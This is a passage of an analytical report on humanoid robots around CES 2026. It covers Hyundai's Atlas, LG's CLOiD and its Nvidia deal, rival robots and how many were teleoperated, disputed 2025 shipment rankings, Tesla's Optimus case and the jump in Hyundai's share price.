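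That same patience makes Hyundai's orders weak evidence that Atlas is worth its price. If Hyundai Motor paid Boston Dynamics, say, $100,000 for a robot, Boston Dynamics would record a sale, but the group would receive no outside money. It would gain only if the robot saved more than it cost to build and run. Orders from unrelated companies, which Boston Dynamics hoped to supply from early 2027, will be better evidence.

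The price also matters to shareholders because the group's companies have different owners. A high internal price would benefit the group's companies and also executive chair Chung Euisun, through his personal stake in Boston Dynamics. Outside investors in Hyundai Motor would have good reason to ask how the group sets that price. Boston Dynamics may struggle to bargain with Mobis if it cannot easily buy its actuators elsewhere.

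Another risk is that several problems could occur at once. If car sales fell sharply, Hyundai would need fewer robots and have less money for the robot factory. A fault in Mobis actuators could stop robots at many Hyundai plants, halting the work they had taken over.

Rival car makers may also hesitate to buy from Boston Dynamics, because a humanoid's cameras record the workplace around it and they might not want a Hyundai subsidiary to have those recordings. Boston Dynamics already requires customers of its AIVI-Learning inspection service to share data. If it did the same for Atlas, it might have to find most of its 21,000 outside buyers in other industries.

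### LG's robot for housework

LG Electronics chose the home as the first setting for CLOiD, the robot it presented at CES under the slogan "Zero Labor Home". CLOiD has a head and two arms with five-fingered hands, and each arm has seven degrees of freedom, like a human arm. It moves on a wheeled base, which makes it less likely to fall over near children but confines it to one floor of a house with stairs.

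For the show, LG planned a scene in which CLOiD takes milk from a refrigerator and puts a croissant in the oven for breakfast. Once the family has left, it starts the washing machine, then folds and stacks the dried clothes. LG's description gives no times for these chores. Speed would matter at breakfast, but a robot that took five minutes to fold each shirt could still be useful while the family was out.

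CLOiD can tilt its torso to reach lower, but LG says only that it can pick up objects "from knee level and above", so it apparently can't pick clothes up off the floor. That is a serious limitation for a robot that does laundry. One advantage is that LG also makes refrigerators, ovens and washing machines, and can design them to work with the robot. A CES demonstration with LG's own appliances is therefore little evidence of how well CLOiD would work in a kitchen with other brands.

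LG set no price for CLOiD and did not say whether or when it would sell the robot, TelecomTV reports. LG also launched Axium, a brand of robot actuators, at the show. LG Electronics already makes more than 40 million motors a year, mainly for its appliances, according to *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입* (박, 2026). Even if CLOiD never sells well, LG could supply actuators to other robot makers.

### Adding legs with Nvidia's help

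Seven months later, LG announced a humanoid that will walk. Its memorandum of understanding with Nvidia is dated August 13, 2026, according to the LG announcement reported in GamesBeat's *LG moves ahead on next-generation walking humanoid robot with Nvidia tech*. LG's chairman, Koo Kwang-mo, and Jensen Huang attended the signing at Nvidia's headquarters. The companies plan to show the robot in the first quarter of 2027. Such memorandums are usually not binding, so LG and Nvidia could still delay or drop the project.

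Nvidia will supply the Jetson Thor computer and the GR00T robot foundation model. The Next Web's *LG’s humanoid robot arrives in 2027, running Nvidia’s Isaac GR00T* (2026) adds that the robot will use Halos, Nvidia's safety system. LG Electronics will make the actuators, LG Innotek the sensors and LG Energy Solution the batteries. 许 reports in *LG与英伟达签署协议* that LG Display will contribute a curved screen that works from −30 to 85 °C. 许 also reports that LG Electronics has a pilot production line for actuators in the South Korean city of Changwon. Like Hyundai, LG would therefore supply most of the parts for a robot it builds itself.

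LG planned to test the wheeled CLOiD on its own washing-machine production line in Tennessee before the end of 2026, the first real job announced for the home robot. Starting in a factory makes sense because a production line is more predictable than a family kitchen, and LG's staff can be there when something fails. The company also planned to open a center in Seoul in 2026 where robots repeat movements to produce the training data that GR00T needs for a new robot.

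The memorandum covers cars and data centers as well as robots. Nam (2026), in *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year*, describes it as a wider partnership between the two groups. It includes an 80-megawatt data center in Cheonan, South Korea, planned for the first half of 2028. A million of the T4000 robot computers that Nvidia launched at CES would draw about as much power. The data center may well be worth more to Nvidia than the humanoid.

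Huang greeted Koo in August with the words "It's real!", and the two held up a miniature two-legged robot for photographers. 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "리얼!" 구광모도 "리얼"…현실이 된 LG·엔비디아 '로봇 동맹'*, notes that its upper body resembled CLOiD and that LG had not confirmed whether the design was final. In *NVIDIA and LG are building a next-generation humanoid robot*, TweakTown expects the full-sized version to appear at CES in January 2027.

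## Which other humanoids were at CES, and what did they do there?

Atlas and LG's CLOiD were two of many humanoids at CES. The show's directory listed 38 companies in its humanoid category, more than in earlier years, according to 21stCenTech's *CES 2026 Lists 38 Companies In The Humanoid Robotics Category* (2026). Li (2026), in *Chinese Innovation Shines at CES 2026*, cites official figures that 21 of them (55 percent) were Chinese. By comparison, Chinese companies made up about a quarter of all exhibitors.

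Humanoid makers were still a small part of the show. The Consumer Technology Association's *CES 2026* counts more than 4,100 exhibitors, so the 38 in the humanoid category made up less than 1%. The industry site CNMRA (2026) thinks more companies than that may have shown humanoids. Some of the robots were at chip makers' booths. Intel showed RoBee, for example, and AMD unveiled a humanoid with the Italian start-up Generative Bionics.

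The T800's size and price and the A2's size in this table come from dev.ua's *The Age of Humanoids and Physical AI* (2026). The figures for Neura's two robots come from Robozaps, a robot dealer. The GR-3's price comes from *New frontiers in robotics at CES 2026*, by the robotics researcher Hickson (2026).

| Robot | Maker | Size | Price | Control at CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Unitree | 1.3 m, 35 kg | Under $15,000 | Boxing largely teleoperated, dances pre-programmed |
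| T800 | EngineAI | 1.73 m, 75 kg | From $25,000 | Not disclosed |
| A2 | AgiBot | 1.69 m, 69 kg | Not stated | Partly teleoperated |
| GR-3 | Fourier | Full-size | $100,000 | Not disclosed |
| 4NE1 | Neura | 1.8 m, 80 kg | €98,000, or €60,000 each for 20 or more | Not disclosed |
| 4NE1 Mini | Neura | 1.32 m, 36 kg | €19,999 | Not disclosed |
| HMND 01 Alpha | Humanoid | Adjustable height, on wheels | Not stated | Not disclosed |
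| Onero H1 | SwitchBot | Not stated, on wheels | Under $10,000 | Apparently autonomous |

### Boxing and dancing

Unitree drew large crowds with G1 robots that boxed each other, and sometimes visitors, in gloves and headgear. The G1 is about as tall as an eight-year-old, based on measurements in *China's Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest* (Qiao, 2025). In *What I learned from boxing a robot*, Morris (2026) describes fighting one for about four minutes. His punches made it stagger, but it kept coming, and at one point it threw a series of punches at empty air. Unitree ended the round by having the robot lie down as if knocked out.

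Morris says the robot costs under $15,000. Hickson reports that the boxing robots start at about $6,000, but that may be the price of a different Unitree model.

According to Hickson, Unitree's show was still largely remote controlled. *Unitree Robotics at CES 2026*, published by RobotShop, which distributes the robots, describes the dances as choreographed routines. In the boxing, a person probably chose the punches while the robot's own software kept it upright. Unitree's staff told Hickson that they add disturbances to the robots' training simulations so that the robots can cope with shoves on the show floor.

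The boxing was a fair test of balance, because nobody could program the robot in advance for exactly when and how hard a visitor would hit it. Gizmodo's *Humanoid Robots Are Here… and Embarrassingly Bad at Being Our Servants*, which is scathing about most of the show, praised how well the G1s recovered from blows. BGR's *4 Cool Robots You Might Have Missed From CES 2026* (2026) called the fighting itself "more clunky than impressive".

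A separate robot fight night took place at an arena near the show. Cameras and motion-sensing Nintendo controllers tracked human pilots at the ringside, and the robots copied their movements. The Star's *Humanoid robots go for knockout in high-tech Vegas fight night* (2026) describes wild misses that made the audience laugh. Such fights produce recordings of human movement that engineers can use to train robots.

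EngineAI, another Chinese company, brought its T800 and some smaller humanoids that tumbled, danced and boxed. TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* says its reporter never saw one land a punch. The T800's joints can produce up to 450 newton-meters of torque, according to dev.ua. That is about 2.6 times what each of Atlas's shoulders would need to hold 50 kilograms at arm's length. But a kick needs maximum torque for only a fraction of a second, so the figure doesn't show that the T800 could hold a heavy load for long.

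### Reception work and care

AgiBot made its American debut at CES and brought its whole range. AGIBOT (2026) presents the full-size A2 as a guide for showrooms and receptions, the half-size X2 as a robot for entertainment, research and teaching, and the G2 as a factory robot. The company also showed a robot dog and a robot hand. The G2 has a humanoid upper body on wheels. A company representative gave BGR the usual reasons for using wheels in factories: battery life and flat floors.

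At AgiBot's booth, the company's robots posed for selfies, copied dance moves and served drinks that someone else had prepared. An operator partly controlled the A2, for safety reasons according to dev.ua. The A2 had earlier walked 106 kilometers from Suzhou to Shanghai, a record for a humanoid according to CleanTechnica's *Competitors Pull Ahead on Tesla’s Technology Tangents at CES* (2026). The walk is good evidence that the robot's legs are durable, but not that it has the other skills it needs to greet visitors.

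In its press release, AgiBot describes its 5,000 robots as "deployed at scale in real-world operations" and contrasts them with rivals that are still testing prototypes. It lists uses including factory work, stage performances, research and collecting training data, but doesn't say how many of the 5,000 work in factories.

Fourier designed the GR-3 for care homes and hospitals. It has a soft, upholstered body, touch sensors, expressive eyes and 55 degrees of freedom, one fewer than Atlas. At CES it played tic-tac-toe with visitors by placing foam cubes on a board. Hickson was pleased to get a tie. TechRadar's reporter lost, although he sometimes had to straighten cubes that the robot couldn't place properly.

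A simple program can play tic-tac-toe without losing, so the hard part for the GR-3 was handling the cubes. That skill matters for a robot that might one day hand a patient a glass of water. Hickson reports that the robot's main customers are still research laboratories.

### Machines for factories and homes

Neura, a German company, launched a new version of its 4NE1 and a smaller model, the 4NE1 Mini. RoboHorizon's *NEURA Robotics Opens Preorders for €98k Porsche-Designed Humanoid* (2026) reports that chief executive David Reger promised in a booth interview to start shipping the Mini in April 2026 and the large robot as early as June. The Mini can carry only 3 kilograms, and Neura aims it at research, education and light office work.

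Neura advertises that the large 4NE1 can lift up to 100 kilograms, twice Atlas's maximum, and BGR's *CES 2026* repeats the figure without describing such a lift. Lifting that much would be very hard for an 80-kilogram robot. If it held the load 25 centimeters in front of the middle of its feet, it would have to shift its center of mass about 31 centimeters backward to balance (100 × 0.25 ÷ 80). The Consumer Technology Association's *NEURA Robotics* mentions industrial and household demonstrations at the booth but names no particular task.

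The British company Humanoid demonstrated a real factory task at an exhibit it shared with the German parts maker Schaeffler. Hickson watched its robot, the HMND 01 Alpha, move metal rings smoothly from one bin to another. This resembles the parts sequencing planned for Atlas, but if the rings were all alike, the robot didn't have to find the right part among many. Schaeffler's other humanoid partner at the show, Agility, displayed its legged factory robot.

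Two Chinese companies, Robotera and X-Humanoid, also demonstrated humanoids at CES. Gasgoo's *The tech extravaganza becomes home turf* (2026) praises companies for showing complete tasks instead of single movements, and reports that Robotera's L7 handed out water, carried bags and threw away trash. But ROBOTERA (2026) says the L7 was demonstrating full-body teleoperation, so a person may have been controlling it for much of this. X-Humanoid (2026), by contrast, calls its own live demonstrations "fully autonomous". Its Tien Kung 2.0 sorted parts, which is a more useful skill if the company's description is accurate.

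SwitchBot, which makes smart-home devices, wants to sell the Onero H1, a robot with two arms, a friendly face and 22 degrees of freedom, as a household helper. A company representative told Engadget that it would go on sale in 2026, probably near the end of the year (*Switchbot came to CES with a laundry robot*, 2026). The robot at the show had simple claws, while the one in SwitchBot's promotional video had five-fingered hands and also washed windows and put away dishes. SwitchBot plans to sell both versions, but the one with claws may not be able to do everything shown in the video.

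### Slow chores and breakdowns

The Star's *Humanoid robots pour coffee, fold laundry at CES. Painfully slowly* (2026) describes robots pouring coffee, playing ping-pong, dealing poker hands and folding laundry within a few feet of one another. S&P Global's *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five* (2026) reports that CLOiD took a little over 30 seconds to put one towel into a washing machine. The Onero H1 took about two minutes to load each garment, according to Gadget Review's *CES 2026’s $10,000 Household Robot Hero*. At that rate, loading 20 garments would take 40 minutes.

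Even a slow robot could save its owner time if it worked unsupervised, but the machines at CES needed a lot of attention. While TechRadar's reporter watched, the Onero H1 left part of a garment hanging out of the washing machine, failed to close the door and didn't detect the problem. A remote operator would probably have spotted it, which is one reason to think the robot was acting autonomously. On the first day, Gizmodo found that the H1 could only spin back and forth. CLOiD also faltered while folding towels, and LG's staff quickly gathered around it.

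Breakdowns are more dangerous when a robot has legs. Gizmodo reported that Zeroth's 77-kilogram Jupiter robot stopped working and fell face first onto a journalist from The Verge.

Gizmodo's *Some Robots at CES Are Actually Impressive* is more favorable to the slow robots, arguing that a slow autonomous robot deserves more respect than a faster one with a hidden operator. That is a reasonable way to judge progress. LG says CLOiD worked autonomously, but slowness alone doesn't prove autonomy, since teleoperated robots are often slow too.

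Bill Ray, chief of research at the market research firm Gartner, told Bloomberg that humanoids look great walking on stage but are "entirely impractical in use". He expects robots built for one job, such as mowing a lawn, to dominate for now. BGR likewise found that the robots at CES could do only the very specific tasks they had been trained to do.

### Why hands are the hard part

The Star reports that fine motor control, particularly of the thumb, has been a major obstacle for years. A thumb presses against the other fingers, which lets a hand pinch a towel or hold a cup. Without one, a hand can do little more than hook, scoop or push.

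Pressing with the right force is as important as putting the fingers in the right place. To hold an object between a thumb and a finger without dropping it, a hand needs at least

squeeze = weight ÷ (2 × friction)

where friction is a number for how well the surfaces grip each other. A paper cup with 0.3 kilograms of coffee in it weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the friction is 0.4, the robot has to squeeze with about 3.7 newtons, a little less than the weight of four small apples. If the cup is wet and the friction drops to 0.2, the necessary force doubles to about 7.4 newtons, and the cup may buckle. As the robot pours, the cup gets lighter and the coffee moves around, so the right force keeps changing.

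Cameras can't measure that force, and the fingers often hide the spot where they touch the object. Several makers at CES therefore emphasized touch sensors. The Chinese company PaXini showed a hand with nearly a thousand in each fingertip, according to CNMRA.

Sharpa's robots illustrate how much harder handling objects is than moving fast. Its humanoid, North, returned ping-pong balls and missed only occasionally. Sharpa says North is fully autonomous and reacts in 0.02 seconds, about a tenth of the time a person needs. The robot keeps the same grip on the paddle throughout a game, so it mainly has to see the ball and move its arm. A Sharpa robot was extremely slow at dealing blackjack, which requires sliding a single card off a pack without taking two. BGR, which also saw one make a paper windmill, wrote that it seemed to be "triple-checking before every action". Sharpa's hand has 22 degrees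 of freedom, as many as Tesla's newer one, so having too few joints was probably not the main problem.

### Who stayed away

Tesla had no exhibit. Electrek's *Elon Musk wishes NVIDIA luck on self-driving* (2026) reports that Musk followed the event on X. TechRadar writes that Optimus "showed up briefly but left with Elon Musk", but gives no time or place. The remark is hard to reconcile with Electrek's account and may have been a joke.

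TechRadar also reports that Figure's newest humanoid, Figure 03, and 1X's home robot, Neo, were not at CES. CleanTechnica reports that Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese car maker XPeng, was missing too.

Two other accounts connect Neo with the show. Particle's *CES 2026 Puts Humanoids in the Spotlight*, a short news summary, says that 1X "presented" the robot. Gadget Flow's *Inside CES 2026 home robots* (2026) puts Neo in its headline and describes its features and pricing but mentions no booth or demonstration. TechRadar's account is more convincing because its reporter walked the show and looked specifically at home robots. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoids conquered CES 2026* (2026) also omits Neo from its list of robots the team saw, but this is weak evidence because the list leaves out Unitree's G1 too.

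Neo, the best-known American home robot, was probably absent from CES, so visitors could not compare it with CLOiD or the Onero H1. TechRadar notes that most of the humanoids that might reach homes in 2026 were not at the show.

### Why so many Chinese companies came

Chinese makers said they came mainly to become better known abroad and win orders. Several also hoped to find new uses for their robots in other countries, according to *Over 10 Chinese Embodied Intelligence Developers to Participate in CES 2026* (Liu, 2025). Many of the makers, including AgiBot and Noetix, were exhibiting for the first time. Unitree had set an encouraging example in 2025, when it sold every product on display at its small booth.

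Noetix cofounder Zhang Shipu told Gasgoo that the company was targeting North America, Europe, the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea, and wanted to reach the "thousand-unit level" by the second quarter of 2026. Western exhibitors had similar motives. Neura's Reger said CES stood out for the chance to meet important decision makers.

Booster, a Chinese maker of child-sized humanoids, took orders at its booth and had sold every robot on display by noon on January 9. Gasgoo sees this as a sign that Chinese companies have moved from showing technology to selling it. But a booth holds few robots, and Hickson describes Booster's as $10,000 machines for teaching robotics, lined up as if in a classroom. Galaxea, another Chinese exhibitor, was selling a $70,000 humanoid to research laboratories and was especially popular with American institutions. These buyers want a robot to study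 or program, so it can be useful to them long before it is fast enough for a factory.

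## How did observers rank Atlas against Optimus and the Chinese robots?

Reviewers at CES could compare Atlas with dozens of other humanoids, but not with Optimus, because Tesla had no exhibit. Anyone who ranked Atlas above Optimus that week relied on specifications, videos and company plans.

### Awards and press verdicts

Atlas won the show's official robot award. According to the Consumer Technology Association's *2026 Best of CES Winners, Awarded by CNET Group* (2026), journalists from seven publications, including CNET, PCMag and Mashable, chose winners in 22 categories and one overall winner. In *Hyundai's Atlas humanoid wins best robot award at CES 2026*, Byun (2026) reports that CNET praised Atlas for its humanlike walk, its industrial design and how close it was to factory use, and called it "the best of the bunch" among the humanoids.

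These reasons combine two robots, the prototype that walked and the product version meant for factories, which stood still. CNET also expected Atlas to start work in Hyundai's plants in 2026, but Boston Dynamics had scheduled that year's robots only for Hyundai's training center and Google DeepMind. The two losing finalists Byun names, Jackery's Solar Mars Bot and Beatbot's RoboTurtle, are not humanoids, so the judges were comparing very different machines.

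Other publications chose different winners. Gizmodo gave an award to LG's CLOiD, calling it a "perfect mix of cute, functional, and probably too ambitious". Engadget picked SwitchBot's Onero H1, according to Mat Smith's newsletter for the site, although the robot had struggled to load a washing machine. AGIBOT published a list of awards it had won, including some from the website Netzwelt for two of its humanoids and its robot dog. With so many awards available, a single one is weak evidence of how a robot ranks.

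TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff gave a more useful verdict, because he explained it and had seen many of the rivals up close. He wrote that Atlas "may, in fact, be the best of them". He had watched an early Atlas struggle with doors and obstacles at DARPA's 2015 contest, and was struck by how easily the new one got up from an awkward position on the floor. He also thought its skills were not gimmicks prepared for the day, and that Boston Dynamics was promising less than the makers of home robots.

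Ulanoff also credited Atlas with a better sense of its surroundings than most robots at the show. That claim is harder to accept because an engineer was steering Atlas on stage and could see the surroundings for it. Ulanoff's ranking covers only the robots at CES.

### Electrek's table of Atlas and Optimus

Electrek, a news site about electric cars, went further and wrote that Atlas "is emerging as the leader in humanoid robots". Its editor, Fred Lambert, cited Boston Dynamics' long experience with robots, Hyundai's manufacturing and Google's AI. He also argued that there was no evidence that Tesla led its competitors.

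He argued partly that Atlas was already doing useful work in Hyundai's factory in Georgia while Optimus was falling over under remote control. The claim about Atlas is too strong, because The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Named 'Best Robot'* describes only a recent trial there, in which Atlas lifted objects, with regular work to start in 2028. A trial can show that a robot can do a task, but the factory does not depend on the robot to do it.

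Lambert supported his verdict with a table of the two robots. Its main figures are these:

| Property | Optimus (second generation) | Atlas (electric) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.73 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 57 kg | 89 kg |
| Walking speed | 8 km/h (target) | 9 km/h |
| Payload | 20 kg | 50 kg |
| Hands | 11 degrees of freedom | "Simple grippers" |
| Price | $20,000 to $30,000 (claimed) | None given |

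The table compares an Optimus that Tesla presented in December 2023 with an Atlas that Boston Dynamics presented two years later. In the meantime, Tesla had shown a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and a third-generation robot was on the way. The table is also out of date on Atlas's hands, because the product version at CES had four fingers instead of simple grippers.

Only two of the Optimus figures are marked as targets or claims, but more of them should be. Tesla gave the same height, weight, speed and carrying capacity when it announced the robot in August 2021, before it had built one. Boston Dynamics (2026) gave no walking speed for Atlas at the launch, and the 50-kilogram payload in the Atlas column also comes from a specification sheet for a robot that nobody had seen move in public.

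The payload comparison favors Atlas more than it should. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms only for a moment, and its sustained payload is 30 kilograms. The table does not show whether Tesla's 20 kilograms is a momentary or a sustained figure. If it is sustained, Atlas's advantage falls from 2.5 times to 1.5 times, and the two robots would carry about the same share of their own weight, 33 percent for Atlas (30 ÷ 90) and 35 percent for Optimus (20 ÷ 57). Atlas would still be the better choice for heavy car parts, but mainly because it is bigger.

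The two companies also intend their robots for different work. Lambert describes Optimus as a cheap general worker for factories and eventually homes, and Atlas as a premium machine for demanding industrial jobs. A light robot is safer if it falls over in a kitchen, so a lower weight and payload are not simply weaknesses.

### Who shipped the most humanoids in 2025?

The research firm Omdia ranked makers by how many robots they delivered to customers. Boston Dynamics was not near the top because it had not yet delivered any of the product version of Atlas. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports Omdia's estimate that roughly 13,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025. AgiBot shipped the most with 5,168, followed by Unitree with about 4,200 and UBTech with about 1,000. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most, according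 to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

Firms such as Omdia usually build these estimates from company statements and interviews with suppliers, distributors and customers, and fill the gaps with their own judgment. The gaps are large in this industry because most makers are private and report the figures that suit them. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Booster gave its total shipments since it was founded, UBTech gave the value of its deals in yuan, and Robotera gave the value of its orders. Converting these figures into robots delivered in 2025 requires guessing at prices and delivery dates.

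Unitree had published no sales figure for 2025 when Omdia made its estimate. On January 22, 2026, Unitree announced that it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025 and built more than 6,500. Unitree (2026) claimed first place worldwide at the top of its press release. Shen, in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*, compares the delivery figure with Omdia's estimate of 4,200. If Unitree's number is right, Omdia missed about 1,300 robots from one of the best-known companies in the industry, and its exact total for AgiBot suggests more precision than its method can offer.

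The firms also disagree about the size of the whole market:

| Source | All makers, 2025 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, January 2026 | about 13,000 | 5,168 | about 4,200 |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | First place | Second place |
| IDC | over 18,000 | about 5,200 | Second place |
| Unitree's own figure | | | over 5,500 |

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts installations instead of shipments and puts Tesla fifth. Tesla was not selling Optimus, but a robot it uses in its own buildings can count as installed. The third total comes from IDC (2026), and CGTN (2026) reports IDC's figure for AgiBot. AgiBot's total barely changes between the research firms' counts, but its market share falls from 40 percent in Omdia's count to 29 percent in IDC's.

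Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each firm counts as a humanoid. Some may exclude robots with a humanoid upper body on wheels, or robots the size of a child. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) describes AgiBot's range as full-size, half-size and wheeled. Unitree left its wheeled robots out of its total and advised against adding different types together. CGTN reports that only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots were full-size, and Unitree's best-known model, the G1, is 1.3 meters tall.

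Unitree ranks first under either definition if its figure of 5,500 is true, because that is higher than AgiBot's total even when AgiBot's wheeled robots are counted and Unitree's are not. *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Unitree repeated the figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where false numbers carry legal penalties. By June 2026, Fortune was quoting Omdia figures that put both companies above 5,000. AgiBot may well have been ahead in full-size robots, but nobody has published a comparable ranking of those alone.

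Shipment totals do not measure how much useful work the robots do. IDC found that more than 85 percent of the robots went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That leaves at most about 2,700 of the 18,000 IDC counted for everything else, including factories and warehouses.

Omdia's forecasting record is another reason for caution. Its *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted that the market would pass 10,000 robots a year by 2027, but it did so in 2025. Omdia now predicts 2.6 million in 2035, which would require shipments to grow by about 70 percent a year for ten years.

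### The case for Tesla

Elon Musk made the case for Optimus on Tesla's earnings call on January 28, 2026, three weeks after CES. In the transcript published by VectorShift, he says humanoid robots pose three especially hard problems: building a hand as capable as a human one, developing AI that copes with the real world, and manufacturing in large numbers. He thinks Tesla is the only company able to do all three.

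When an analyst asked about Chinese start-ups, Musk answered that China would be by far the toughest competition because it is very good at manufacturing and also good at AI, though he expected Optimus to be more capable than any Chinese robot he knew of. He added that "we don't see any significant competitors outside of China", which leaves out Atlas. He had also not mentioned Atlas on X during the first days of CES, though he was commenting freely on Nvidia's self-driving technology.

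Tesla's supporters can point to its plan to build far more robots than Hyundai. Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use their space in its Fremont, California, factory for robots, with a long-term goal of a million a year, compared with the 30,000 Hyundai plans. Tesla also designs its own AI chips and can reuse software from its cars. If it reached the price it has promised, a customer could buy roughly five Optimus robots for the price of one Atlas, which RobotDyn's *Hyundai Motor Soars as Robotics Revolution Looms* estimates at $136,000. Boston Dynamics has published no price. In *Tesla Earnings*, Morningstar raised its estimate of the value of Tesla's shares after the earnings call and listed the plan to mass-produce humanoids among the highlights.

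Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the Optimus program, said the robot's close resemblance to a person would help it learn from watching people work. Atlas can't learn how to use its backward-bending knees or spinning torso from videos of people.

Some of Musk's other answers weakened his case. He said Optimus was still in research and development, had done only basic tasks in Tesla's factories and was not in use there "in a material way". He expected no significant production until about the end of 2026. He also said that nothing in Optimus comes from an existing supply chain, so production would grow more slowly than for a normal product and at the pace of the slowest supplier. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, designed every part of Atlas to suit car suppliers. Tesla's experience of building cars should still help it run a robot factory, but Hyundai has more. Gizmodo puts Hyundai's sales at about 7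 million cars a year and Tesla's at about 1.8 million.

Of the three abilities Musk named, Tesla had shown an impressive robotic hand by January 2026. Its robot AI was unproven outside the company, and it was still planning mass production.

### The case for the Chinese makers

Supporters of the Chinese companies base their case on robots that customers already have. Anyone could order a Unitree G1 in January 2026, and BGR's *China's Humanoid Robots Are Coming For The US Market* gives its price as $13,500. Nobody could buy an Optimus, and Boston Dynamics had no Atlas robots available for new customers until 2027. AgiBot says it has moved from testing its technology to delivering robots in batches, for uses including shows, shops, factories and research.

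Early sales can also improve later robots. The maker learns from each delivery which parts break and what customers try to do, and larger orders make parts cheaper. Cheaper robots attract more laboratories, whose software makes the robot more useful to the next buyer. A company that doesn't sell its robot until it is ready for factory work misses these benefits.

BGR adds that Chinese companies filed 7,705 humanoid-related patents over five years, while American companies filed 1,561. Patent counts are weak evidence of quality because many patents protect minor details, but they show how much effort is going into the field. Musk's remarks are better support because he named China as the toughest competitor even though he has reason to play down his rivals. Bloomberg's *China's Humanoids Were Everywhere at America's Top Tech Show* (2026) described the crowd of Chinese robots at CES as a visible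 sign of one of his worries.

These arguments are more about business than ability. A G1 that boxes visitors and a humanoid that sequences car parts each count as one shipment. BGR gives China a clear lead only in quantity and leaves open who makes the better robots.

### One set of robots, several rankings

The disagreements are easier to follow with all four makers side by side. This table uses what was known in January 2026:

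| | Atlas | Optimus | AgiBot A2 | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained | 20 kg (claimed) | Probably lower | Probably lowest |
| Maker's humanoid shipments in 2025 (Omdia) | No product versions | A few hundred at most | 5,168 | About 4,200 |
| Price | About $136,000 (outside estimate) | $20,000 to $30,000 (target) | Not stated | $13,500 |
| Control in demonstrations | Piloted on stage, some autonomous work at the booth | Mostly teleoperated | Partly teleoperated | Teleoperated boxing, pre-programmed dances |

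The payload entries for the Chinese robots are guesses based on their size and purpose. The A2 weighs 69 kilograms and is designed for reception work, and the G1 would have to lift more than half its own weight to match Optimus's payload. The shipment figures are company totals, so AgiBot's include its smaller and wheeled models.

Atlas ranks first for payload, AgiBot for shipments and Unitree for price. Atlas also has the best claim to first place for autonomy, because Boston Dynamics ran autonomous demonstrations at its booth and had earlier published an uncut video of Atlas sorting robot parts. There is too little evidence to rank Optimus, AgiBot and Unitree on autonomy, because the public had mostly seen them under remote control or following fixed routines.

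An overall score would not settle the ranking. A reviewer could leave out the A2, which has no published price here, and give each of the other robots one point for first place, two for second and three for third. Optimus and the G1 tie for second in autonomy, so each would get 2.5 points, the average of second and third place.

| | Atlas | Optimus | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 1 | 2 | 3 |
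| Shipments | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Price | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total (lowest wins) | 8 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The G1 wins narrowly, but the result depends on the weights and on whether the reviewer trusts an outsider's guess at the price of Atlas. If the reviewer counts payload twice, Atlas wins with 9 points and the other two tie at 10.5. If the reviewer ignores the prices of robots that nobody can buy yet, Atlas and Optimus share second place for price, and Atlas ties with the G1 at 7.5.

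A buyer would do better to start with the job the robot has to do. Atlas is the only one of these robots that would suit a car factory that needs 25-kilogram parts lifted all day, though the factory would have to wait for it. For a university with $20,000 to spend on a walking robot for its students, the only option is the G1.

### What investors thought

Gizmodo instead asked which company's "outlandish narrative" was more plausible. It argued that Tesla's high stock market value rests partly on Musk's story about robots, and that Hyundai now had a competing story backed by the company that pioneered modern legged machines. Gizmodo called both stories hype and picked no winner, but investors soon put a lot of money behind Hyundai's.

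The Korea Times (2026) reports that Hyundai Motor's shares had barely moved for several years, and links their recent rise to growing confidence in the company's robotics plans. The shares rose by as much as 14.9 percent on January 7, two days after Atlas walked on stage, and jumped another 15 percent on January 21. Claims Journal's *Hyundai Motor Value Leaps Past GM's as Atlas Fuels Robot Fever* (2026) reports that they had by then gained 85 percent since the start of the year, making Hyundai worth $76.4 billion, more than General Motors. Analysts at KB Securities, quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026), saw Hyundai as the only car maker able to compete with Tesla in robotics.

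Some of the enthusiasm faded quickly. Financial News (2026) reports that on January 22 the shares touched 590,000 won and then closed at 529,000 as investors took profits. That was still 78 percent above their price at the end of 2025.

Atlas was not the only reason for the rise in Hyundai's shares. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor shares rise 15% to hit record high* (2026) also mentions speculation about a closer partnership with Nvidia. It quotes Shin Yoon-chul of Kiwoom Securities, who thought the plans for Atlas could not fully explain the first jump because Hyundai planned only about 30,000 robots by 2028. According to Daily Sabah's *Hyundai shares jump 15% amid deeper Nvidia collab speculation*, he also pointed out that Hyundai had shown the product version only as a static model.

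A rough calculation supports Shin. An 85 percent rise to $76.4 billion means Hyundai Motor gained about $35 billion in value in three weeks. If the group sold 30,000 robots a year at $136,000 each, it would take in about $4.1 billion a year. At a 10 percent profit margin, earning $35 billion would take about 86 years. Investors must have been counting on much larger sales later, big savings in Hyundai's own factories, or benefits from Nvidia that had little to do with Atlas.

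The gain was also about ten times the value of Boston Dynamics implied by the price reported for SoftBank's stake six months later. The most optimistic securities firms valued Boston Dynamics at nearly twice the gain, so some analysts could justify the rise. But Hyundai Motor owns only part of the company, so its shareholders would receive only part of any profit from Atlas.

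## How far has Hyundai got with putting Atlas to work?

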